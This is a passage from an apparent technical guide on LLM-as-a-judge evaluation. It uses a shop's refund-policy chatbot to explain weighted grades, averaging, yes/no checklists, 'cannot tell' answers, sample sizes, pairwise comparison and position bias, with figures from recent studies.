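Most of the gain from using the mean comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half a point. On those pairs, the mean was higher for the better response 72% of the time. This adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, which is nearly all of the gain. The gain was smaller when the judges reasoned first, because reasoning tends to concentrate the probability on one grade.

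Adding more grades did not help. With 99 grades instead of nine, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. The accuracy of its mean grades also fell, to 86.7%.

The mean assumes that the grades are equally spaced. If the shop only needs to know which of two replies is better, it can avoid this assumption by calculating how likely each reply is to get the higher grade. In the example above, the first reply gets a 5 and the second a 4 with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The reverse happens with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the first reply leads by 0.30. In the experiment, this method was about as accurate as the mean.

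#### Other signals inside the judge

Girrbach and colleagues tested the probability-weighted grade alongside two other remedies for ties and unstable grades. One is to ask the judge whether a response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. The other is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text). The table shows how often each method picked the preferred response, averaged over ten benchmarks. The researchers broke ties between printed grades at random.

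| Judge | Printed grade, 1–10 | Weighted grade | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Weighting helped three of the five judges and hurt the other two. Qwen3's probabilities were a poor guide to quality, and Prometheus, which is trained specifically for judging, didn't follow the prompts that these methods need. The shop should therefore test weighting on pairs where it already knows which reply is better.

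The probability of "yes" was usually close to 0 or 1. That can be enough to order two responses, but it measures degree poorly, and it generally correlated less well with reference ratings than the printed grades did. Probes recovered useful information from the two judges that weighting had made worse, but they need training data and access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial APIs.

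Weighting also helped with choosing among many responses to the same prompt. The researchers collected responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking with one by GPT-5 mini. For Llama 3.3 70B, weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45. The best result, 0.48 for Selene-1, still leaves a lot of disagreement with GPT-5 mini.

#### When the API hides the probabilities

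If the probabilities aren't available, the shop can run the judge several times at a temperature above 0 and average the grades. Grades of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 5 average 4.4. As the number of runs grows, the average approaches the probability-weighted score, but five runs give only a rough estimate. If the judge has a 0.6 probability of giving a 4 and 0.4 of giving a 5, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.22 points.

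Averaging the grades from five runs can still help. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) compared this method with a single grade at temperature 0 and found that it raised the correlation with human scores from 0.635 to 0.666 for GPT-4o and from 0.593 to 0.641 for Llama 3.1 70B. The median and the most common grade did less well because they usually lose the fraction, giving 4 where the average is 4.4.

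### What averaging can and can't remove

Averaging several grades of one reply, like averaging over many replies, doesn't remove errors that the grades share. If the shop forgets to include its refund policy in the judge's prompt, the judge may give a 5 on every run to a reply that wrongly promises refunds for 60 days. The average will then be very stable but too high.

The size of the benefit depends on how correlated the errors are. If each grade's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k grades has an error variance of:

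σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Averaging five grades with independent errors (ρ = 0) cuts the variance to 20% of a single grade's. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.7, averaging five grades cuts it only to 76%, and adding more grades can't bring it below 70%.

#### More runs and more judges

Correlations this high do occur. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had each judge choose the better of two responses several times and took the majority vote. On a deliberately tricky benchmark, the correlation between a judge's errors on repeated runs was 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

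Those were votes on pairs, so the exact figures may not apply to averaged ratings. The evidence for averaging ratings across models is more encouraging. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the average of six judges' ratings on the 0–5 scale had an intraclass correlation of 0.853 with people's scores, while the individual judges reached only 0.596 to 0.816. A mixed panel is therefore worth trying, but the shop should compare it with its best single judge before paying for six.

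#### More criteria

*Making LLM Graders Consistent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends averaging an LLM's scores on many criteria. The LLM writes one or two dozen criteria, which then stay fixed, and scores the text from 1 to 10 on each, ideally in separate calls. According to the post, the average varies less than a single overall grade because the random errors partly cancel, and the choice of criteria affects accuracy but hardly affects consistency.

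Yamauchi and colleagues provide a partial test of that last claim, since they removed the scoring criteria from the prompt and measured the effect on both. Consistency here is Krippendorff's alpha across five runs:

| Judge and benchmark | Alpha with criteria | Alpha without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, BiGGen Bench | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BiGGen Bench | 0.806 | 0.807 |
| GPT-4o, EvalBiasBench | 0.865 | 0.839 |
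| Llama 3.1 70B, EvalBiasBench | 0.768 | 0.725 |

The claim holds on BiGGen Bench, except when GPT-4o graded without reasoning first, in which case alpha fell from 0.912 to 0.818. It fails on EvalBiasBench, which contains flawed answers that the judge had to penalise under the criteria. Accuracy fell, as the post predicts. On BiGGen Bench, the only one of the two benchmarks with human scores, the correlation with those scores fell from 0.666 to 0.591 for GPT-4o and from 0.641 to 0.555 for Llama. The experiment doesn't test the full method, though, because it removed criteria from a single overall grade and didn't average a dozen separate scores.

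Even if the method makes scores steadier, averaging arbitrary criteria can remove real differences between replies along with the noise. It can also hide a low score on the most important criterion. For example, a reply that gives the wrong refund period might score 2 for accuracy but 9 on eleven other criteria. It would average 8.4 and beat a correct reply that scores 8 on everything.

### Setting up the scale

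For the shop, a reasonable procedure looks like this:

1. Use the scale only for something that comes in degrees, such as helpfulness, and check the refund policy separately with a yes/no question.

2. Start with five grades, numbered 1 to 5. In the search experiment, five grades captured most of the benefit of eleven. A few more may help when the goal is to order many outputs.

3. Don't put zero in the middle when the quality runs from absent to strong. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested five models on 16 scales and saw the same overrating of toxicity on centred scales as Vaugrante and Hagendorff did. They recommend scales without negative numbers for such qualities. A centred zero isn't always harmful: Kim and colleagues got almost the same average on Arena-Hard from a −5 to 5 scale as from 0–5.

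4. Describe each grade in terms of what the customer gets. For example, a 3 could mean "answers the main question but leaves out a step the customer needs". Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only grades 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, so the middle descriptions may not improve the judge much. They do tell the staff what a 3 means, and they cost little.

5. Try the scale on a sample and check the grades for bunching. On the 0–5 scale, Kim and colleagues' judge gave the top score in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. At that rate, two outputs picked at random would both get the top score about 62% of the time. If staff see clear differences among the replies that got a 5, the top grade needs a stricter description.

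6. Use the probability-weighted score if the API allows it and it works for the chosen judge. Otherwise, average about five runs.

7. Grade a sample again on a second scale, such as 0–10, and see whether the same bot still wins. Jo and colleagues recommend this check because changing one feature of the scale moved about 20% of texts into a different category (low, middle or high). Detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference to that figure.

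8. Record the judge's exact version, the prompt and the scale. If any of them changes, grade some of the old replies again before comparing the new scores with earlier ones.

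## Asking yes/no questions

A yes/no question works well for checking the refund policy. "Is this a good answer?" is also a yes/no question, but it is no clearer than a scale from 1 to 5, because the judge still has to decide what "good" covers and how good an answer must be to get a yes. The usual fix is to split it into a checklist of narrower questions.

### Splitting the question into checks

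For the shop's bot, the checklist might be:

1. Does the reply state that the shop gives refunds only within 30 days of purchase?
2. Does the reply answer the question the customer asked?
3. Does the policy allow everything the reply promises?
4. Does the reply tell the customer what to do next?

YES is the good answer to all four checks, so the results are easy to add up. Each check should cover only one thing. If the shop asks whether a reply is "accurate and polite", it can't tell from a NO which of the two went wrong.

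The first check applies only when the customer asks about refunds. Suppose 120 of the 200 questions are about refunds, and the bot states the limit in 90 of its replies to them. The pass rate is 90/120, or 75%. If the shop counts the other 80 replies as passes, the rate rises to 170/200, or 85%, even though the bot's replies haven't changed.

A checklist covers only the problems its designer thought of. A rude reply can pass all four checks, so the shop should read some of the replies that pass them all.

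Asking the four questions separately about 400 replies takes 1,600 calls, while asking them together takes 400. Separate calls prevent a halo effect, where the answer to one question influences the answers to the others. They also cost less than four times as much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, judging one criterion at a time with three LLM judges cost roughly 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric at once. The choice didn't change the study's main conclusions.

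### Combining the checks

Suppose a customer wants to return some shoes on day 34. Reply A states the 30-day limit, offers a refund anyway, and explains how to send the shoes back. Reply B states the limit and correctly refuses, but doesn't mention what else the customer could do. Reply C only tells the customer to email the returns team. The weights in this table are 2 for the limit, 3 for answering the question, 4 for staying within policy and 1 for the next step:

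| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the limit | YES | YES | NO |
| Answers the question | YES | YES | NO |
| Stays within policy | NO | YES | YES |
| Gives the next step | YES | NO | YES |
| Count | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Weighted score | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Any failure decides | fail | fail | fail |

A plain count gives every check equal weight, so A and B tie even though A makes a promise the shop can't keep. It can also count one fault twice, because a reply that ignores the question often gives the wrong next step too.

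Weights separate A from B, but they still let strengths make up for a serious failure, so A beats C, which is unhelpful but harmless. The weights also reflect a judgment about how bad each failure is, and readers can't see that judgment in a score of 6 out of 10.

If failing one question means failing overall, A can't make up for its false promise, but B fails too, and the result doesn't show that B was nearly right.

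The rule for combining the answers into a score can change which bot wins. Suppose two bots each write 200 replies, and the judge runs four checks on each reply. The old bot fails one check on each of 40 replies, and the new bot fails all four checks on each of ten replies. Both bots pass 95% of their 800 checks. But if a reply must pass every check, 80% of the old bot's replies pass, compared with 95% of the new bot's.

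Averages hide serious failures in real checklists too. HealthBench scores models on 5,000 health conversations using rubrics written with 262 physicians from 60 countries. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower and they remained unreliable in emergencies.

If one failed check fails the whole reply, each added check also gives the judge another chance to fail a good reply by mistake. If the judge wrongly fails a good reply on 5% of checks, and these errors are independent, a perfect reply has a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of failing at least one of four checks and a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten. When real failures are rare, these false alarms can easily outnumber them.

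The shop should probably let the policy check alone decide whether a reply is acceptable, and report the pass rates on the other three checks separately. It should store every answer so that it can try a different rule later without rerunning the judge.

### Why two grades can rank systems when three can't

There is also a theoretical argument for using only two grades. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, two grades from an imperfect judge are enough to put systems in their true order without any human labels. This generally isn't possible with three or more grades, even with unlimited data.

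#### Two grades

Suppose the judge passes 95% of good replies and also passes 30% of bad ones. If a share q of a bot's replies are good, the judge passes this share of them:

0.30 × (1 − q) + 0.95 × q = 0.30 + 0.65 × q

The judge's pass rate rises with q, the share of replies that are good, so the bot with more good replies gets the higher pass rate. Suppose 70% of the old bot's replies and 80% of the new bot's are good. A judge that passes 95% of good replies and 30% of bad ones will pass 75.5% of the old bot's replies and 82% of the new bot's. Both rates are too high, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6.5, but the order is right. The shop can trust the order without knowing the 95% or the 30%.

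It does need two assumptions:

- The judge makes each kind of error equally often for every system.
- The judge is more likely to pass a good output than a bad one.

The first is more doubtful. Suppose only 65% of the new bot's replies are good, but its bad replies are so fluent that the judge passes 50% of them. The judge then passes 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.65, or 79%, of the new bot's replies, and the worse bot gets the higher pass rate.

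A judge may also favor its own outputs. Vossler and colleagues show that the order is still recoverable if the first assumption holds for every system except the judge itself and there are at least two judges and four systems.

#### Three grades

Now suppose the judge grades each reply 1, 2 or 3:

| Grade | Old bot | New bot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 |
| Average | 2.10 | 2.00 |

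If the judge is always right, the old bot is better. But perhaps the judge is harsh on middling replies and gives a 1 to half of those that deserve a 2. Then the true grades are:

| True grade | Old bot | New bot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 |
| Average | 2.20 | 2.30 |

In this case, the new bot is better. Both explanations fit the judge's grades perfectly. In both, the judge treats the two bots alike, and a better reply is never more likely to get a 1. Grading more replies wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same shares of each grade.

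With two grades, pass and fail, systems differ only in their pass rates. The judge's errors can shrink the differences between those rates, but they can't change the order of the systems. With three grades, one system can get both more 1s and more 3s than another. Which system is better then depends on how the judge confuses each grade with the others, and that can't be determined from the grades alone.

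The shop could settle the matter by having staff grade some of the replies that got a 1. Vossler and colleagues note that prior knowledge of the judge's likely errors can also help, and that some systems differ so much that their order isn't in doubt.

#### What the result means in practice

The theorem doesn't show that yes/no questions give better rankings in practice. The researchers compared rankings from LLM judges with the true rankings on five benchmarks. Averaging the judges' scores gave a rank correlation of 0.72 on GPQA and 0.83 on MMLU-Pro, where the judges marked answers right or wrong. The correlation was 0.89 for summaries and 0.97 for MT-Bench, the two benchmarks with human ratings on longer scales. These results don't show that longer scales are better either, because the tasks differ. GPQA is hard for the judges, while the models tested on MT-Bench were easy to tell apart.

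When the researchers relaxed the assumption of equal errors, the rankings stayed fairly stable on every benchmark except Omni-MATH, where solutions could earn partial credit. There, ordinary 95% intervals for a model's rank contained the true rank only 54% of the time. Allowing for large differences in how the judges treated the models raised this to 90%.

The two-grade result also assumes that quality has only two levels. If replies can be slightly or badly wrong, and the judge misses more of the slight errors, it will be more lenient to a bot that makes slight errors, which breaks the assumption of equal errors. A narrow question such as "Does the policy allow everything the reply promises?" is therefore safer than "Is the reply good?"

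### How well checklists work

There is little direct evidence that a checklist beats one overall grade. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites CheckEval, a method from 2024, as showing that yes/no checklists raise agreement, but that result comes from much older models than today's.

The study's own, more recent experiments tested several judges on nine datasets with human labels. Two datasets used yes/no criteria and seven mostly used grades. The table shows how often three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) exactly matched the human label. Where several people rated each output, it also shows how often one rater matched the rounded average of the others.

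| Dataset | Answers | LLM judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | yes/no | 76–79% | – |
| HealthBench (health advice) | yes/no | 70–80% | – |
| LFQA (long answers) | grades | 65–72% | 55% |
| USR, Topical-Chat (dialogue) | mostly grades | 59–66% | 62% |
| USR, PersonaChat (dialogue) | mostly grades | 58–61% | 73% |
| FED (single turns) | mostly grades | 58–61% | 64% |
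| FED (whole dialogues) | mostly grades | 47–57% | 65% |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | grades | 39–55% | – |
| ELLIPSE (learner essays) | grades | 14–30% | 51% |

It isn't fair to compare the yes/no rows with the five-answer rows, although the yes/no rows look better. A random guess is right half the time with two possible answers and a fifth of the time with five. The datasets also cover different tasks, and nobody judged the same outputs in both formats. HealthBench had refined its criteria to suit an LLM grader, which may have made that dataset easier.

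The results on the graded datasets are more worrying. On HelpSteer2, always giving the same grade would have been right 60% of the time, more often than any of the three LLM judges. On all seven graded datasets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, so agreement between judges is poor evidence that they are right. The yes/no results are also a concern, because a judge that is wrong on one check in five is too unreliable to decide what happens to a single customer.

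Yes/no checks may at least be cheaper. The study also tested Jev, a classifier-like model that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. It scored 81% on RiceChem and 77% on HealthBench. Across all nine datasets, the LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev. Jev's significant losses to the LLM judges were all on graded datasets, and three of its four significant wins were on yes/no datasets.

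Splitting a judgment into parts also shows where a judge is weak, which a single overall grade would hide. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had six LLM judges mark plans in which a model chooses software tools to carry out a request. The judges gave separate marks for the choice of tools, the inputs to each tool, the order of the steps, and whether the plan covered the whole request. The study compared these marks with scores from a program that had a verified plan for each request. When Gemini 2.5 Pro also saw the verified plan, it agreed with the program on coverage 93% of the time but on order only 64% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B was the best judge of order, at 86%, and the worst judge of tool choice, at 71%.

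The study also compared a prompt that set out a rubric for each part with a free-form prompt. With one judge, the structured prompt improved the match by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With another, it improved the match by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones. This comparison tests how to set out the questions, so it is only indirect evidence that checklists work better than a single grade. It suggests that the benefit depends on the judge and the task.

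### When both answers are defensible

Suppose the bot writes, "We can sometimes make exceptions, so it's worth asking." Whether this promises something outside the policy depends on how strictly you read "promise". With a yes/no check, the judge and the staff each have to pick an answer, and they may pick differently even if they understand the reply the same way.

This can lead the shop to choose the wrong judge. Suppose staff label 100 replies, of which 70 are clear and 30 could go either way, and they pass all 30 doubtful ones. Judge A gets every clear reply right and identifies the same 30 as doubtful, but fails them. Judge B passes the doubtful replies but gets 15 clear replies wrong. The shop picks judge B because it agrees with the staff on 85 replies, while judge A agrees on only 70. But the shop could probably fix judge A's only fault by adding a line to the prompt about how to treat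 doubtful cases.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual rating format, where a rater picks one answer, with a format where the rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply. The study covered nine LLMs and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. A judge chosen for its agreement with raters' single answers could perform 31% worse than the judge chosen using the fuller answers.

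In one toxicity task, Guerdan and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when they compared judges on single answers. Mistral Small, which had ranked second to last, came first when they counted all the reasonable answers. The judges also differed in how they settled doubtful cases. When a judge had picked the negative answer about a summary's fluency, the estimated chance that it also considered the positive answer reasonable ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

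The size of the effect is uncertain because the human data contained only single answers. The researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted both answers, and tried a range of values based on the LLMs' behavior. Some judges were misranked even when the researchers assumed that people would never accept both, because the LLMs sometimes did.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a clearly defined "maybe", which raters must choose whenever both yes and no are reasonable. If the shop already has single answers from its staff, it doesn't have to start again, because in the experiments, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items was enough to recover most of the benefit.

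#### Does a middle verdict help?

Verma and colleagues also recommend allowing a middle verdict. Their judges could give 0, 0.5 or 1, and gave 0.5 in 12% to 28% of verdicts. To test a two-grade version, the researchers converted each 0.5 to a 0 or a 1. This completely changed the ranking of the judges, and the researchers concluded that the middle verdict carries useful information.

The test can't support that conclusion, because it converted each 0.5 to whichever value agreed with the reference program, so every middle verdict counted as correct. GPT-OSS-20B, which used 0.5 often, rose from 84.0% to 97.0%, while QwQ-32B, which used it less, rose from 87.6% to 94.7%. If the judges had been forced to choose between 0 and 1, they would have gotten some of those verdicts wrong.

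In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and 97% of their disagreements involved at least one 0.5, the middle verdict. The two judges agree on 97% of verdicts if every 0.5 counts as a pass and on 73% if every 0.5 counts as a fail, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.3 either way. Removing the middle verdict would therefore have left most of the real disagreement, but as disagreement about what counts as a pass.

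### When to allow "cannot tell"

Before adding a third answer, the shop should find out why the judge would need one:

- The reply may be partly right. For example, it gives the 30-day limit but counts from delivery instead of purchase. The check is asking two things, and the shop should split it.
- Both answers may be defensible, as with the hint about exceptions. The shop can write a rule, such as "count a hint of an exception as a promise", or allow MAYBE.
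- The judge may lack a fact. If the bot approves a refund and the prompt doesn't give the purchase date, nobody could say whether the reply follows the policy. The shop should add the date, or allow CANNOT TELL if it doesn't have it.

CANNOT TELL is only useful if it leads to something different, such as a member of staff looking at the reply. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Suppose passing a bad reply costs the shop $20, failing a good one costs $4 in needless rewriting, and a staff check costs $1 and always gets the right answer. If the reply has a probability p of being good, the expected costs are:

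- Pass it: $20 × (1 − p)
- Fail it: $4 × p
- Send it to staff: $1

Sending the reply to staff is cheaper than passing it when p is below 0.95, and cheaper than failing it when p is above 0.25. So the judge should answer CANNOT TELL when p is between 0.25 and 0.95. If a staff check cost $4, failing a doubtful reply would never cost more than checking it, and the shop wouldn't need the CANNOT TELL answer.

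A judge's CANNOT TELL answers won't follow these limits exactly. If the API gives the probability of YES, the shop can apply the limits itself, after checking the probabilities against human labels. Jev's probabilities were fairly accurate on the two yes/no datasets in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. In a simulation, sending only Jev's uncertain answers to an LLM judge could match the best LLM judge for 7% of its cost on RiceChem and 16% on HealthBench. But this hardly improved accuracy, because the LLM judges made many of the same mistakes as Jev.

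If the judge can only answer yes or no, the prompt should at least specify what to do when it is unsure. In AgentJudgeBench, judges that didn't have the verified plan were instructed to give full marks by default. Verma and colleagues tried a default of 0.5 instead on hard requests. Agreement with the reference program improved by at most 1 point for plans from the three strongest models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for plans from the two weakest. Passing doubtful cases therefore favors the weakest systems most, which again breaks the assumption of equal errors.

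The shop also has to decide how to report CANNOT TELL answers. Suppose 150 of 200 replies pass, 30 fail and 20 get CANNOT TELL. Leaving out the 20 gives a pass rate of 150/180, or 83%, but the true rate could be from 75%, if all 20 are bad, to 85%, if all are good. Reporting all three numbers is better, especially if the judge answers CANNOT TELL more often for one bot than for the other.

### How many replies to check

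Suppose the old bot passes the policy check on 140 of its 200 replies (70%) and the new bot on 160 of its 200 (80%). The difference is 10 points, but some of it could be luck in which questions the customers asked. If we treat the two sets of replies as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.043

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 8.4 points, either way, so the difference is between about 2 and 18 points. The new bot is probably better, but the shop can't tell whether the improvement is tiny or large. With 100 replies from each bot, the interval would run from about −2 to 22, and the shop couldn't be confident that the new bot was better. To narrow the interval to 5 points either way, the shop would need about 570 replies from each bot.

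The shop can do better without any more replies, because both bots answered the same 200 questions. Suppose the results line up like this:

| | New bot passes | New bot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old bot passes | 130 | 10 |
| Old bot fails | 30 | 30 |

Only the 40 questions on which the bots differ affect the comparison. The standard error is now:

√(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)² / 200) / 200 = 0.031

Pairing the results shrinks the interval to between 4 and 16 points because the bots tend to fail on the same questions. If their failures were unrelated, pairing would make almost no difference.

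Neither interval accounts for the judge's own errors. With the lenient judge from the earlier example, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 6.5 on average, no matter how many replies the shop checked.

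## Comparing outputs and forcing a ranking

As well as choosing between two replies, a judge can put a longer list in order:

> A shop gives full refunds within 30 days of purchase and none after that. A customer asked: {question}. Here are five replies, labelled A to E: {replies}. Order them by how well they serve the customer, best first, without ties. Return only the letters.

Either way, the result is only relative, so both bots could still be getting the refund policy wrong. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) adds that a win rate doesn't show whether wins were narrow or by a wide margin, and that comparisons alone aren't enough for anyone who needs a safety threshold.

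Sood thinks the loss is often acceptable because the size of a gap between two ratings may mean little. In one public dataset, the judge gave exactly 0.85 out of 1 to 61% of 480 responses. But when it gave two responses different scores, a stronger model agreed 73.6% of the time about which was better. This shows that the judge's ratings are better for ordering responses than for measuring their quality. The judge saw each response alone, so this result doesn't test direct comparison.

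### Picking the best of several replies

Some systems write several responses to each prompt and have a judge choose which one to send. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures how much of the possible gain the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

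Suppose random picks have an average quality of 0.70, the best picks 0.80 and the judge's picks 0.73. The judge improves on random picks by 0.03 out of a possible 0.10, so recovery is 30%. A judge that does no better than chance scores 0%.

Landesberg had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but recovery was only 21.0%. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. Some prompts get poor responses from every model, and a judge that gives all of those responses low ratings raises its correlation without getting better at choosing between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different ratings, so two responses to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time.

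To see whether direct comparison would help, Landesberg tested the same judge on 7,000 pairs:

| | Ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, leaving out ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the gain came from breaking ties. On 3,662 pairs, the ratings tied even though the reference scores differed. Direct comparison gave a winner for 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5's ratings were too coarse to separate many responses that it could rank correctly by direct comparison.

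The comparison prompt allowed ties, so this wasn't a test of forced choice. In 500 of the pairs, one response was deliberately unhelpful, which made them easy to judge and raised the recovery figures. The source of the reference scores is also uncertain. Sood reports that GPT-5 supplied the scores in a public sample from a related Landesberg project. If it also supplied them here, the test partly measures how consistent GPT-5's judgments are.

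The results with four candidates are weaker. In an exploratory analysis, comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of the prompts had all six possible comparisons. When Landesberg collected all six, comparison did worse than ratings:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with ratings | Recovery with all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

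It also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's ratings recovered far more here than the 21% in the main test, so the experiments probably differed in more than the number of candidates. Still, a gain with two candidates doesn't guarantee one with four.

### When two replies are almost equally good

*The Coin Flip Judge?* shows the opposite problem, in which judges picked winners even though their own ratings of the two responses were almost the same. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of deliberately close responses, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The two responses' average ratings differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

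The flips were concentrated in about half the pairs, where 23.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, compared with 2.9% in the other half. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 1, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

The experiment shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so these flips reflect both random variation and position bias. The experiment was also small and tested only two small, older models from one company.

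Both findings can be true because they concern different pairs of replies. In Landesberg's test, the accuracy of direct comparison rose from 66.3% when the gap in quality was small to 94.1% when it was large. A comparison can reveal a difference that the ratings don't show if one reply is better. But when the replies are equally good, the judge usually picks a winner anyway, based on chance or something irrelevant.

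Forcing the judge to choose between equally good replies does little harm if a shop is deciding which reply to send, since either will do. It may not distort a win rate either. Suppose the shop compares a new bot with its old one on 200 questions. The new bot's reply is better on 80, the old bot's is better on 40, and the two are equally good on the other 80. Counting each tie as half a win gives the new bot a win rate of (80 + 40) / 200, or 60%. If the judge picks at random when the replies are equal, the expected win rate is also 60%. But if it picks the friendlier of two equal replies, and the new bot's is always friendlier, the win rate is 80%.

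### Position bias

The order of the replies can affect the judge's choice. Padolsey tested eight models and found that they chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Small changes to the prompt or the labels could shift this by 5 to 10 percentage points or more. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points but often didn't remove it. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", telling the judge to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points.

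The bias also depends on the rest of the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science news articles in both orders. The judges had to pick a winner, and the summaries were of similar length. The table shows how often each judge picked the same position both times, which means that it changed its mind about which summary was better:

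| Judge | Article before summaries: first / second | Article after summaries: first / second |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 52.3% / 1.0% | 7.2% / 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% / 17.3% | 10.2% / 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% / 11.7% | 8.4% / 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% / 5.9% | 11.3% / 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. DeepSeek strongly favored the first summary when the article came first, and the second when the article came last. So moving the customer's question from the top of the shop's prompt to the bottom may reverse the bias.

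GPT-OSS-120b had almost no overall lean toward either position when the article came last, but its verdict still depended on the order for 24% of pairs. A judge can favor the first position on some pairs and the second on others, so its average lean can be small even when order changes many verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50% for 21 judges on MT-Bench. The gap was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also one of two judges that gave very consistent answers on repeated runs despite a strong position bias.

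A judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap on MT-Bench was only 4.1 points. But *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, classed 908 of the model's pairs as biased. The model picked the second position both times in 794 of them, and the first position both times in only one.

#### Judging every pair in both orders

The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the replies the second time. A bot that wins both times gets a win, and if the verdict flips, each bot gets half a win.

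Suppose the shop does this for 100 questions. The new bot wins both times on 60, the old bot wins both times on 22, and the verdict flips on 18. The new bot's win rate is:

(60 + 18 / 2) / 100 = 69%

If the judge picked the first reply in all 18 flips, the new bot would have scored 78% if it were always shown first and 60% if it were always shown second. Swapping the order gives the midpoint, 69%.

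*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses a stricter rule, in which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. Under that rule, the new bot has 60 wins, the old bot has 22, and 18 pairs have no winner. The shop should report all three counts, because dropping the 18 pairs would give the new bot 60 wins out of 82, or 73%, and make its lead look bigger.

The 200 verdicts still come from only 100 questions. If we count each flip as half a win, the standard error is:

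√((0.60 + 0.18 × 0.25 − 0.69²) / 100) = 0.041

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 61% to 77%.

Swapping the order of the replies cancels a bias towards one position, but it can't show which reply is better if the judge chose by position alone. If the judge picked the first reply every time, its verdict would flip on every pair and the win rate would be 50%, however much better one bot was. If many verdicts flip, the shop should therefore try a better judge or prompt before paying for more comparisons.

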